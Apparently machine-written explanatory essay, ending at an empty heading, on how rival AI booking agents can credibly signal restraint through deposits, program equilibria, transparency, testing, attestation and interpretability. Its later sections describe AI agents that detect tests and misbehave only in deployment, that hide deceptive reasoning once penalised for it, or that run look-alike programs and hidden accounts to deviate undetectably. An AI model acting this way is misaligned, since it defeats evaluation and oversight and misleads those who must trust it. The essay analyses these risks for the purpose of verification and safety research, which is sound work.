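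Losing a reputation can be a cost too, if that reputation brings in future business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either serve its customers honestly or cheat them once and start again in a worse position. Suppose the agent handles $100 of customers' money at a time, earns a 5% fee and could steal half. If starting again costs $10, cheating yields $40 immediately, compared with $5 for honest work. Reputation therefore restrains the agent only if cheating would cost it more than $35 in future income. If it would also forfeit a $20 stake, the threshold drops to $15. These sums ignore the costs of providing good service and tying up the stake, both of which make honest work less profitable. A better reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer, because it brings in more money to steal as well as more future income.

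There is no direct evidence on costly signals between AI agents. Experiments have concentrated on free messages, as in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026). In its one-shot games, pairs of cooperative agents cooperated almost fully, but pairs with one selfish agent cooperated only 27% to 51% of the time in three of the four games. Researchers have not tested whether a language model would consider an attack less likely after a rival sends a costly signal, or whether an aggressive model would decline to send one.

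### Copies, new names and other people's money

An operator could have one copy of its agent pay a deposit and another block-book under a different name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so a penalty may miss the one responsible. The best solution is to attach the deposit to something all the copies share, such as the retailer's account with the van pool. Any block booking for that retailer would then forfeit the deposit, whichever copy made the booking. This also helps with what Patell and Guest call type shift, a change in the sender's aims after it sends its signal. If a retailer replaces its agent's model overnight, the deposit still binds the account.

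Giving up a permission is a convincing signal only if the rival can rule out substitutes, such as a hidden account. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post, notes that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before opening itself to inspection. A booking agent could likewise set up a second account before giving up its permission on the first.

An agent can escape a bad reputation by discarding its identity. Gatta and colleagues' model suggests countering this by making a trusted identity slow to rebuild, or by demanding a stake that the agent loses even if it changes its name. Under the first remedy, honest newcomers must also work for a long time before anyone trusts them. A stake lets a newcomer offer collateral on its first day, but favours agents with rich owners.

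The principal, not the agent, usually bears the cost of a signal. This isn't a problem if the agent faithfully counts its principal's losses as its own, or if the principal itself decides whether to pay. But an agent that is careless with its principal's money might pay any fee, whatever it planned to do next, so its payment would reveal nothing about its intentions. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans own and AI agents run, with their own money and computing power. An agent that needed these resources for its goals would have something to lose. Unlike taking away a permission, the proposal relies on agents having lasting goals and managing resources to serve them, which is a forecast about future systems.

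### When the receiver misreads the signal

A costly signal can still fail if the other side doesn't notice or understand it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Yoder notes that a receiver may not know which issue a gesture concerns. If a retailer gives up block-booking in one region, its rival may see this as a promise of restraint or only as a loss of interest in that region.

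Even rare failures to observe a payment make peace less likely in the conflict game. Suppose each agent misses the other's payment 1% of the time and doesn't know whether the other has seen its own. An agent that has paid and seen its rival pay might then refrain while the rival, having missed the agent's payment, escalates. Agents with low costs find this risk too great and stop paying. With a fee of 0.2, the probability of peace falls from 96% to 91%. If the agents miss 5% of payments, it falls to about 73%.

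The agents can reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand on the amount and meaning of the payment, and by having the platform send both of them the same receipt. This may be easier for software agents than for states, since a platform can fix the format of a deposit but nobody can fix the meaning of a troop withdrawal. A receipt still proves only that the payment arrived. To judge whether an aggressor would have paid the same amount, the receiver also needs a good estimate of μ. If both agents believe that μ is 0.1 but some hawks stand to gain 4, a fee of 0.2 will look convincing even though those hawks will pay it.

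## What changes when agents can read each other's code?

With a deposit, a rival knows what an agent would lose by attacking but still has to predict what the agent will do. The two booking agents could avoid this guesswork by leaving tonight's decision to programs that can read each other's code. Each agent sends the van platform a short program. The platform gives each program the other's code, runs both, and makes the bookings they choose.

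Game theorists call this a program game. Each player submits a program that takes the other side's source code as input and returns an action. In a program equilibrium, neither side can gain by replacing its program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004 and proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce by independent choices, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against rivals trying to minimise its payoff. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the theorem.

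For an agent with c = 5, the worst a rival can do is escalate, and the agent then loses 5 by escalating too. Programs can sustain peace because the agent loses nothing, which is better than losing 5. They can also sustain some wasteful outcomes for the same reason. If both agents escalated at random one night in ten, for example, each would lose about 1.8 a night on average, which is still less than 5.

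### A program that refrains only with its copy

Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare texts. The simplest, CliqueBot, refrains if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise escalates. If both agents submit CliqueBot, both refrain and get 0. If one agent submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot escalates, and the first agent loses at least its cost c.

This works even for dominant hawks. An agent with c = 0.05 would gain 0.05 by attacking a rival that was certain to refrain. But CliqueBot refrains only against CliqueBot, so an agent that submits an attacking program ends up in mutual escalation and loses 0.05. Beliefs alone could never make two hawks refrain, but readable code can, because each agent's choice of program affects what the other program does.

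CliqueBot's weakness is that it ignores what the other program does. Cooper and colleagues point out that two slightly different versions of it will defect against each other. If one developer used a different variable name or added a space, two peaceable retailers would block-book against each other. The platform could publish an official text for everyone to submit, but after an update, agents with the new version would escalate against agents with the old one.

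### Restraint that depends on a proof

A more robust program would check how the other program behaves. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses one such program, now known as DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In the conflict game, DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will refrain from escalating against it. It refrains if it finds one and escalates otherwise.

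No program can exploit DupocBot, because it refrains from attacking only after proving that the other program will also refrain. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so it can't prove that an attacker will refrain.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This outcome is hard to predict because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both copies would defect.

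The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both copies refrain". If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and refrain, which makes the statement true. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, without knowing whether such a proof exists. Löb's theorem then implies that it does. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which guarantees that the proof fits within k characters once k is large enough.

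The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself and means "if Ψ has a proof, then both copies refrain".

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The proof system can check proofs, so it can also prove that Ψ has one.
2. Combining these two proofs gives a proof that both copies refrain. The copies find it and refrain.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, both copies refrain. But that is exactly what Ψ means, so this argument has just proved Ψ.
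4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and both copies refrain.

DupocBot cooperates with programs written differently from itself, as long as it can verify that they will cooperate with it. One example is a program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply the other program's.

The proof search in the paper could be very slow because it tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. But the result doesn't depend on the order, so a programmer could have the program try the known proof first. Two DupocBots would then finish in a fraction of a second.

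### Why the benefit of the doubt can backfire

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", escalates only if it can prove that the other program will escalate. It therefore never exploits a program that would have refrained, but two copies with large enough k escalate against each other. If the statement "both copies escalate" has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and escalate. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists, so both copies do escalate.

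Critch and colleagues conclude from this that organisations that stay at peace only because they can't predict each other may start a conflict by becoming transparent. Such organisations should first change their rule from "attack if we learn that the others will attack" to "hold back once we know that they will hold back".

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that, for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program is the other with the two actions swapped. In their proof system, swapping the actions turns any proof into another of the same length, so DupocBot's search succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate. That is impossible,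 so both searches fail and each program takes its default action.

In the conflict game, CupodBot would lose 15 against DupocBot even though it was going to refrain. CupodBot refrains only because its search found nothing, and DupocBot cannot prove within its own limit that the search will fail. In general, proving that a search of a given length will fail may take a proof longer than that length. Some pairings of programs remain undecided for this reason.

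Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code.

### Running the other program

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. If the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another, without end. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that refrains with a small probability ε, without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result.

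Suppose both agents submit this program with ε = 1%. Each run has a 1% chance of refraining immediately, which ends the chain, and otherwise starts another simulation. The chain ends after about 100 runs on average. The last program refrains, the one that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both agents are certain to refrain. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that this also holds when the agents use different values of ε.

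With three retailers, each program would have to simulate the other two, each of which would simulate two more. At ε = 1%, every run would start almost two new ones on average, so their number could grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They also proved that without a shared stream, simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. The van platform could provide such a stream.

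### What happens to the fear spiral

The table gives the payoffs to an agent with c = 5 in the conflict game, with k large.

| Agent's program | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot | Against "always escalate" | Against "always refrain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 0 | −4.9 | −5 | 0 |
| **CupodBot** | −15 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Always escalate** | −5 | −5 | −5 | −4.9 |
| **Always refrain** | 0 | 0 | −15 | 0 |

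Against these four rivals, DupocBot never does worse than always escalating, and it does better by 5 against another DupocBot. It never refrains against an attacker, so its row doesn't include the loss of 15 that drives the fear spiral. An agent that submits DupocBot can therefore be peaceful without first estimating the chance of attack.

The same program suits agents with other costs. If every agent in the standard example submits DupocBot, they all get 0, and any agent that switched to an attacking program would lose c. The probability of peace is then 100%, compared with about 96% with a fee and 67.5% with talk. It stays at 100% even if μ rises to 4, which makes 40% of agents dominant hawks and reduces the probability of peace with a fee to at most 36%. Since a hawk and a peaceable agent submit the same text, a reader can learn from it what they will do tonight but not what they want.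 The reader would also see any software fault, because the code determines what the program does, whatever its author intended.

Readable code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual escalation is still an equilibrium, because no program earns more than −5 against one that always escalates. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise is also an equilibrium of the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore what they read.

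Readable code does make war less stable, however. In the original game, learning agents could stay at war forever, because the first to show restraint lowered its own payoff. In the program game, an agent can switch to DupocBot without lowering its payoff, and it benefits as soon as it meets another DupocBot. If a population contains only DupocBot and "always escalate", the replicator dynamic leads to peace from any starting point that includes some DupocBots. Without readable code, agents with c = 5 reach peace only if fewer than about a third of them escalate at the start.

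Duclaux and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs. The game had fully cooperative, partly cooperative and fully uncooperative equilibria, but every population ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% did. These figures depend on which programs the researchers included and on an assumption about the undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 96% of the eight-program populations reached full cooperation.

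When programs simulate their rivals with ε = 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance of catching its rival unprepared, so attacking is worthwhile only if its cost is below 0.001, which is true for one agent in 10,000. Each extra 1% of agents that attack would lead only about another 0.015% to attack out of fear, compared with 1.49% in the silent game, so the fear spiral stops almost immediately.

### Programs written by people and by language models

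In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*. The announcement included a short sample entry, which cooperated if the other program would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Many entries were more elaborate, but the top three ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. Luck played a part, since there were only 21 entries and each pair met once. In 100 reruns, the winner came third on average. But the two programs that overtook it had defected against nearly everyone in the original tournament, so the reruns give no more evidence that reading code carefully helps.

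Language models may be better at predicting an agent's behaviour from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they also replaced all other names with meaningless strings.

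If 12% of the programs that a booking agent judged peaceful turned out to attack, agents with costs above about 1.9 would still refrain. But the test was easier than a real conflict. The strategies came from a public library, whose contributors had no reason to disguise an attack. The models also only had to predict how a strategy would behave towards a fixed, simple opponent, whereas a booking agent needs to know how a program will behave towards the agent's own program.

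Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to be cooperative, some to maximise their own payoff, and some to deceive where this would help. In each of ten rounds, each agent read its rival's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the rival's current code while running. The programs played ten turns of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players gain a point by collecting coins of their own colour and make the other player lose two by taking its coins.

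Selfish and deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents overall. In simulations where successful types became more common, selfish agents took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Code reading may have contributed little to the cooperation in these games. The programs analysed their rivals' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. With ten turns per game, a program can copy its rival's last move, but two agents that meet for one decisive confrontation have no earlier move to copy.

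Glass's experiment dropped repeated play and replaced programs with nine strategies written in plain English. In each pairing, one player could share 60 units of money equally or take them all, and its decision could depend on the other player's strategy. A language model read both strategies and applied the deciding player's. The winning strategy shared with those that would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4.

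It is an equilibrium here too for every player to always take, because no other strategy earns more against a player that always takes. But one of the conditional strategies in this pool does at least as well as always taking against every rival, and better against some. An author who thinks any of the nine strategies might turn up should therefore never choose to always take.

The ranking partly reflects the design. Seven of the nine strategies were conditional, so a taker faced retaliation from almost every opponent. Also, when two players each promised to share if the other would, both sharing and both taking were consistent answers, and the judging model chose sharing. DupocBot reaches the cooperative outcome through a proof, whereas Glass's strategies relied on the judging model to select it.

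Conditional strategies can also end up in conflict because they share under different conditions. One of Glass's strategies punished players that shared with takers, including those that shared with everyone. Another protected these unconditional sharers by punishing anyone that took from them. Both strategies shared with some of the others but took from each other. Two peaceful booking agents could likewise end up in conflict if they disagreed about how to treat a third.

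### Agents that learn while reading each other

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) let pairs of simple learning agents predict each other's choices. After each round, the agents adjusted their chances of cooperating outright, of consulting the prediction, and of cooperating in response to it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, naive learners, which treated their opponents as fixed, learned to defect. Learners cooperated reliably when they took into account how their own changes would affect what their opponent learned. With suitable settings, they earned about 29 points each, close to the 30 for full cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this work as evidence that transparent learners don't reach cooperation, but that is true only of the naive learners.

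Naive learners moved away from cooperation even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's simulating program. Against a rival that almost always returns cooperation, a learner does slightly better by cooperating without checking, because this avoids chains of retaliation after a chance defection. But once one learner stops checking, the other can gain by defecting. The same could happen to booking agents after a long peace. Programs that never attack do as well as DupocBot while nobody else attacks, but they give dominant hawks a reason to attack again.

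In chicken, transparency often helped the more aggressive learner. One agent could visibly commit to going straight, leaving the other to swerve. With some settings, both learned to go straight and got the worst outcome. A dominant dove in the conflict game also risks being forced to yield, since it would rather suffer an attack than escalate. If it waits to read a hawk's program before choosing its own, the hawk can submit "always escalate" and attack it safely. The dove can deter this by committing to DupocBot first.

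### Can a neural network submit a readable program?

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long. Today's most capable agents are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on vast numbers of parameters that mean little to a reader. As Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. A rival could simulate the network without understanding it, but would need a copy it can run, and most owners would refuse to provide one for security reasons.

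Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a way round the problem in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An agent can write its strategy as source code, which the other side's language model can read and respond to. Each model repeatedly rewrites its program to do better against its rival's current one, using the scores and any errors as feedback. This worked in several simple coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. Those tasks reward coordination, so they don't test whether a model can recognise a disguised attack.

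In the booking example, a network could choose or write a short program and let it make tonight's decision. The rival would then need to understand only that program. Opaque agents have a good reason to do this when they face DupocBot, because it escalates against any agent it can't analyse, even if that agent is peaceful.

The arrangement works only if the program controls every way the agent can escalate. Otherwise, the agent could submit DupocBot for its main account and block-book through another. The program must also make the decision itself, because a program that calls the network to decide is as hard to read as the network.

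Some decisions are also too vague for a short program. "Block-book" and "book day by day" are clear options on a platform, but whether a rival's price cut counts as an attack is a matter of judgement. A strategy in plain English can cover such cases if the two sides trust a model to interpret it. When Glass had two more models judge his tournament, they agreed with the first model on 97.5% and 96.3% of the decisions. All the disagreements were over borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy counted as cooperative.

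## What if an agent can be only partly seen, or only tested?

DupocBot needs to read all of its rival's code. Two retailers are more likely to have only partial information about each other's agents, such as which company's model they run on or how they behaved in a trial. Duclaux and colleagues call this partial transparency. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the rival's code. The belief is a list of programs the rival might be running, with a probability for each. The rival's actual program determines the belief, but several programs may produce the same one.

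The version of DupocBot for this setting searches for a proof that each program on the list would cooperate with it, and adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds one. If the total reaches a set level, called its caution, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. In the conflict game, the belief thresholds translate into a caution of 94% for an agent with c = 1, 67% for c = 5 and 40% for c = 9.

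Unlike DupocBot, this program can lose 15 to an attacker. Suppose its caution is 70%, and it receives a belief that puts 90% on DupocBot and 10% on a program that always escalates. It refrains, and if the rival is the attacker, it loses 15 even though its proof about DupocBot is correct. Even a peaceful rival may escalate, because each proof covers only what a program would do if it knew exactly whom it was facing, and the rival is uncertain too. If the 10% is accurate and the other programs do refrain, an agent with c = 5 still does better by refraining, since it loses 1.5 on average by refraining and 4.91 by escalating.

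### Two programs that look alike

Suppose agent A can choose between two programs, Lamb and Wolf. They look identical to agent B, but Lamb refrains and Wolf escalates. B's program can respond only to what B can observe, so it does the same thing against both. A can therefore switch from Lamb to Wolf without changing B's action, just as A could switch from refraining to escalating in the original game.

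Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it always has such a substitute, whatever program it starts with, whatever it sees of its rival and whichever action it wants to take. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither side picks its program at random, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In equilibrium, A must be playing a best response to B's action, because otherwise it would switch to a look-alike program that plays one. The same holds for B, so their actions form an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of that game is still the outcome of a pure program equilibrium, as it was with readable code.

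For two dominant hawks with c = 0.05, this removes the peace that readable code made possible. Each would gain 0.05 by replacing Lamb with Wolf, so mutual escalation is the only equilibrium left. Two agents with c = 5 can still keep the peace, because mutual restraint was already an equilibrium for them and an agent that switched to Wolf would lose 4.9. But mutual escalation is also an equilibrium, and they no longer have a program that is safe against every attacker.

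If A has c = 5 and B is a hawk, only B's program needs to be readable for there to be peace. A does not want to attack a peaceful rival, so its look-alikes do no harm, and A can make its restraint depend on what it reads in B's program.

The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. If costs are private, as in the standard example, and every kind of program can look the same, a program's appearance works like cheap talk. The highest possible probability of peace is then 67.5%, as with talk, compared with 100% with readable code. If nobody attaches any meaning to appearances, the probability is zero.

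This result no longer holds if there is even one program that no other program can imitate. The van platform could mark one official program that works like CliqueBot but checks for the mark instead of comparing texts. Even two hawks could then keep the peace, although all other programs would remain unreadable.

### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues tested intermediate levels of transparency in a prisoner's dilemma, the game two hawks face. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and its victim lost 1. The researchers used the following eight programs, adapted to take beliefs as input.

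| Program | What it does when it can see its opponent fully |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
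| DupocBot | Cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Defects if it can prove that the opponent will defect |

Each program's belief was concentrated on the programs most similar to its actual opponent. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, by how often two programs acted differently against the eight opponents and by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. They defined transparency as the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With eight equally likely programs there are three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 66% leaves about one bit, the same as between two equally likely programs.

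The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. The last column gives the uncertainty remaining at the behavioural threshold as a number of equally likely programs.

| Caution | Threshold, similar behaviour | Threshold, similar code | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% | 6.0 |
| 60% | 29% | 20% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 44% | 37% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 48% | 57% | 2.9 |
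| 90% | 66% | 79% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The replicator dynamic switched from mutual defection to cooperation at the same thresholds. With a caution of 80% and behavioural signals, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. Programs with a caution of 100% needed full transparency because anything less left some probability that the other program would defect.

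As with readable code, the exact figures depend on the choice of programs and the assumption about undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold, and cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency. The role of caution does carry over to the conflict game. Agents with low costs of escalating need to be surest of their rivals, so they need the most transparency, and they also start the fear spiral.

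### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Two agents may know little more than that they run on the same code base. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied agents that see a single number indicating how different their policies are. For neural networks, sharing this number is more practical than full transparency, which would require at least one network to take in another at least as large as itself.

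In their example, each player in a prisoner's dilemma chooses a threshold. Each then sees a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no larger than its own threshold. Players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets nothing. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the gap also makes its rival defect 10% of the time, so the player who lowered its threshold gets an average of 2.9 instead of 3.

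In the conflict game, this rule would restrain only some dominant hawks. A hawk that lowered its threshold to 0.5 would always escalate, while its rival would respond only half the time. The hawk would gain 0.05 − c on average, so hawks whose cost c is below 0.05 would attack.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable similarity signal, even one with only two values, can sustain every outcome that full transparency can. The platform's official mark is a signal of this kind. If the signal is the same for all pairs of policies, the equilibria are those of the original game. Agents don't easily learn to use the signal, however. Randomly initialized networks that repeatedly adapted to each other usually ended up defecting. Networks reached partly cooperative equilibria after the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random policies.

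Similarity helps only if it covers whatever determines the agent's choice. Two booking agents may run on the same model but follow different private instructions. If one retailer can tell its agent to block-book without changing the measured similarity, it can deviate without being detected.

### Passing the test and then deviating

A retailer that cannot read its rival's agent might test it in staged bookings. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, the agent can deviate undetectably in any situation the tests don't cover. Even tests that cover every kind of situation fail if the agent can tell they are tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and temporarily reduced emissions.

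*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that puts a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if it never writes insecure code in the tests. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is malicious. If a malicious assistant misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, passing every test would cut that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. If a malicious assistant knows which tasks are tests, it behaves well in all of them, so passing is no evidence that the assistant is safe.

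Suppose instead that a malicious assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, and that it gains from being deployed only if it misbehaves. Its best plan is then to misbehave in about one task in 1,000. This gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it will misbehave about ten times once deployed. The tests therefore catch most malicious assistants and lead the rest to misbehave only rarely.

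Between these extremes, the result depends on whether it is the real tasks or the tests that can be recognised. If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, a malicious assistant can wait for that sign and behave well everywhere else. It will then pass every test, however many are added. If only tests contain signs of what they are, a task without such a sign is probably real. The assistant may therefore misbehave on unmarked tasks, and a test that lacks the sign can catch it.

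When both sides are afraid, the chance of an attack depends heavily on how likely agents are to recognise a real meeting. In the standard example, suppose the van platform bans any agent that escalates in a staged meeting, and that an agent would lose more from the ban than it could gain from an attack. The staged meetings contain no signs that they are tests, but each agent independently recognises the real night with probability r. All agents therefore pass the test, and an aggressive one attacks only if it recognises the real night. At r = 50%, every extra 1% of agents willing to attack frightens another 0.75% into becoming willing too, so the fear spiral dies out. About 4% of agents would attack if they recognised the real night. Half of them recognise it, so about 2% attack, and both sides refrain about 96% of the time. Once r exceeds about 66%, the spiral reaches every agent.

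Current language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice or act on unprompted, and they are not values of r. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

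The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, says that the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. A booking agent that mistook the real night for a simulation could start a conflict without intending any harm.

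One response is to make tests more realistic. Kovařík and colleagues expect capable AI to help write such tests but also to get better at spotting them, and they leave open which effect will be stronger. They also suggest limiting what an agent sees in real use to what it could have seen in a test. A booking platform could do this by presenting every decision in the same format and removing dates and outside information. Such limits are much harder to impose on an agent that browses the web or negotiates freely.

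### Is the inspected program the one that runs?

An agent could show its rival the code of DupocBot and then run something else. The van platform prevents this by running the programs itself, which works if both retailers trust it. Without a trusted third party, the agents need other proof that the program they inspected is the one making the decision.

Computer chips can provide part of this proof. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program and its data even from the machine's operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what is inside. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code and data it has loaded, then signs a report of this fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider compares the fingerprint with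 the one it expects.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to language models. When the environment starts up, it fingerprints the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each answer, it signs a statement that links the weights, instructions, input and output. The statement includes a value chosen by the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old statement. Booking agent A could use such a statement to learn, without access to B's machine, that B's copy of DupocBot had read A's code and returned "refrain".

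This rules out swapping the program after the inspection, but a fingerprint only identifies a program and can't be used to predict what it will do. DupocBot is short enough for an inspector to predict its behaviour by reading its code. For a large network, attestation can show that the deployed model is the one that passed the tests, but a model that recognises tests can pass them and then behave differently once deployed.

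A report on one program also doesn't show whether its owner is running another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same problem with states, which could hide or delete the certificates for some of their computing, and calls for separate checks for undeclared work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to hardware guarantees against cloning, which could prevent secret copies of a protected model but would not stop B from using a different model on ordinary hardware. For the booking agents, a simpler solution is for the platform to accept bookings only from the attested program.

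Sources disagree about how practical attestation is for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run them entirely inside protected environments, because memory is limited and performance suffers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more hopeful because Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has a protected environment built in, but it concludes that using this to verify compliance with rules still requires research. These limits hardly matter for a program of a few lines, which is another reason for an opaque agent to hand tonight's decision to such a program.

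Attestation also requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult for rival states. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares attestation with other ways of checking a computation.

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected environment | A flaw in either undermines the report |
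| Zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private contents | Cryptography | High computing cost |
| Several providers repeating the computation and settling disputes | At least one honest provider | One party cannot check the result alone |
| Fingerprints of the network's internal activity | Statistical evidence | Less certainty than a cryptographic proof |

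All four methods address which computation took place, but none of them shows that the network would also refrain in a new situation.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity, which can reveal some things that tests miss. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all the models it studied distinguish internally between tests and real use at some stage of their processing. An inspector could look for this distinction even if a model never mentions it.

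Inspectors may also be able to make an agent behave during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity to remove the difference. This exposed behaviour that ordinary tests would have missed. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model themselves. A rival inspecting an unfamiliar agent would not know what to look for, even with access to its internals.

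Kovařík and colleagues warn that a strategic AI might learn to mislead these methods too. They cite a related experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model learned to hide the signs but kept misbehaving. That experiment concerned written reasoning, and internal activity may be harder to disguise. Still, a developer that trains a model until an internal detector stops raising alarms may only have taught it to evade the detector.

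Today's interpretability methods provide evidence about a network's policy but not proof, so they can't satisfy DupocBot. They may be enough for an agent that weighs probabilities. If an internal inspection raises an agent's confidence that its rival will refrain from 60% to 70%, an agent with c = 5 no longer has reason to escalate, but one with c = 1 still does, because it needs 94% confidence.

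## How reliable must verification be?

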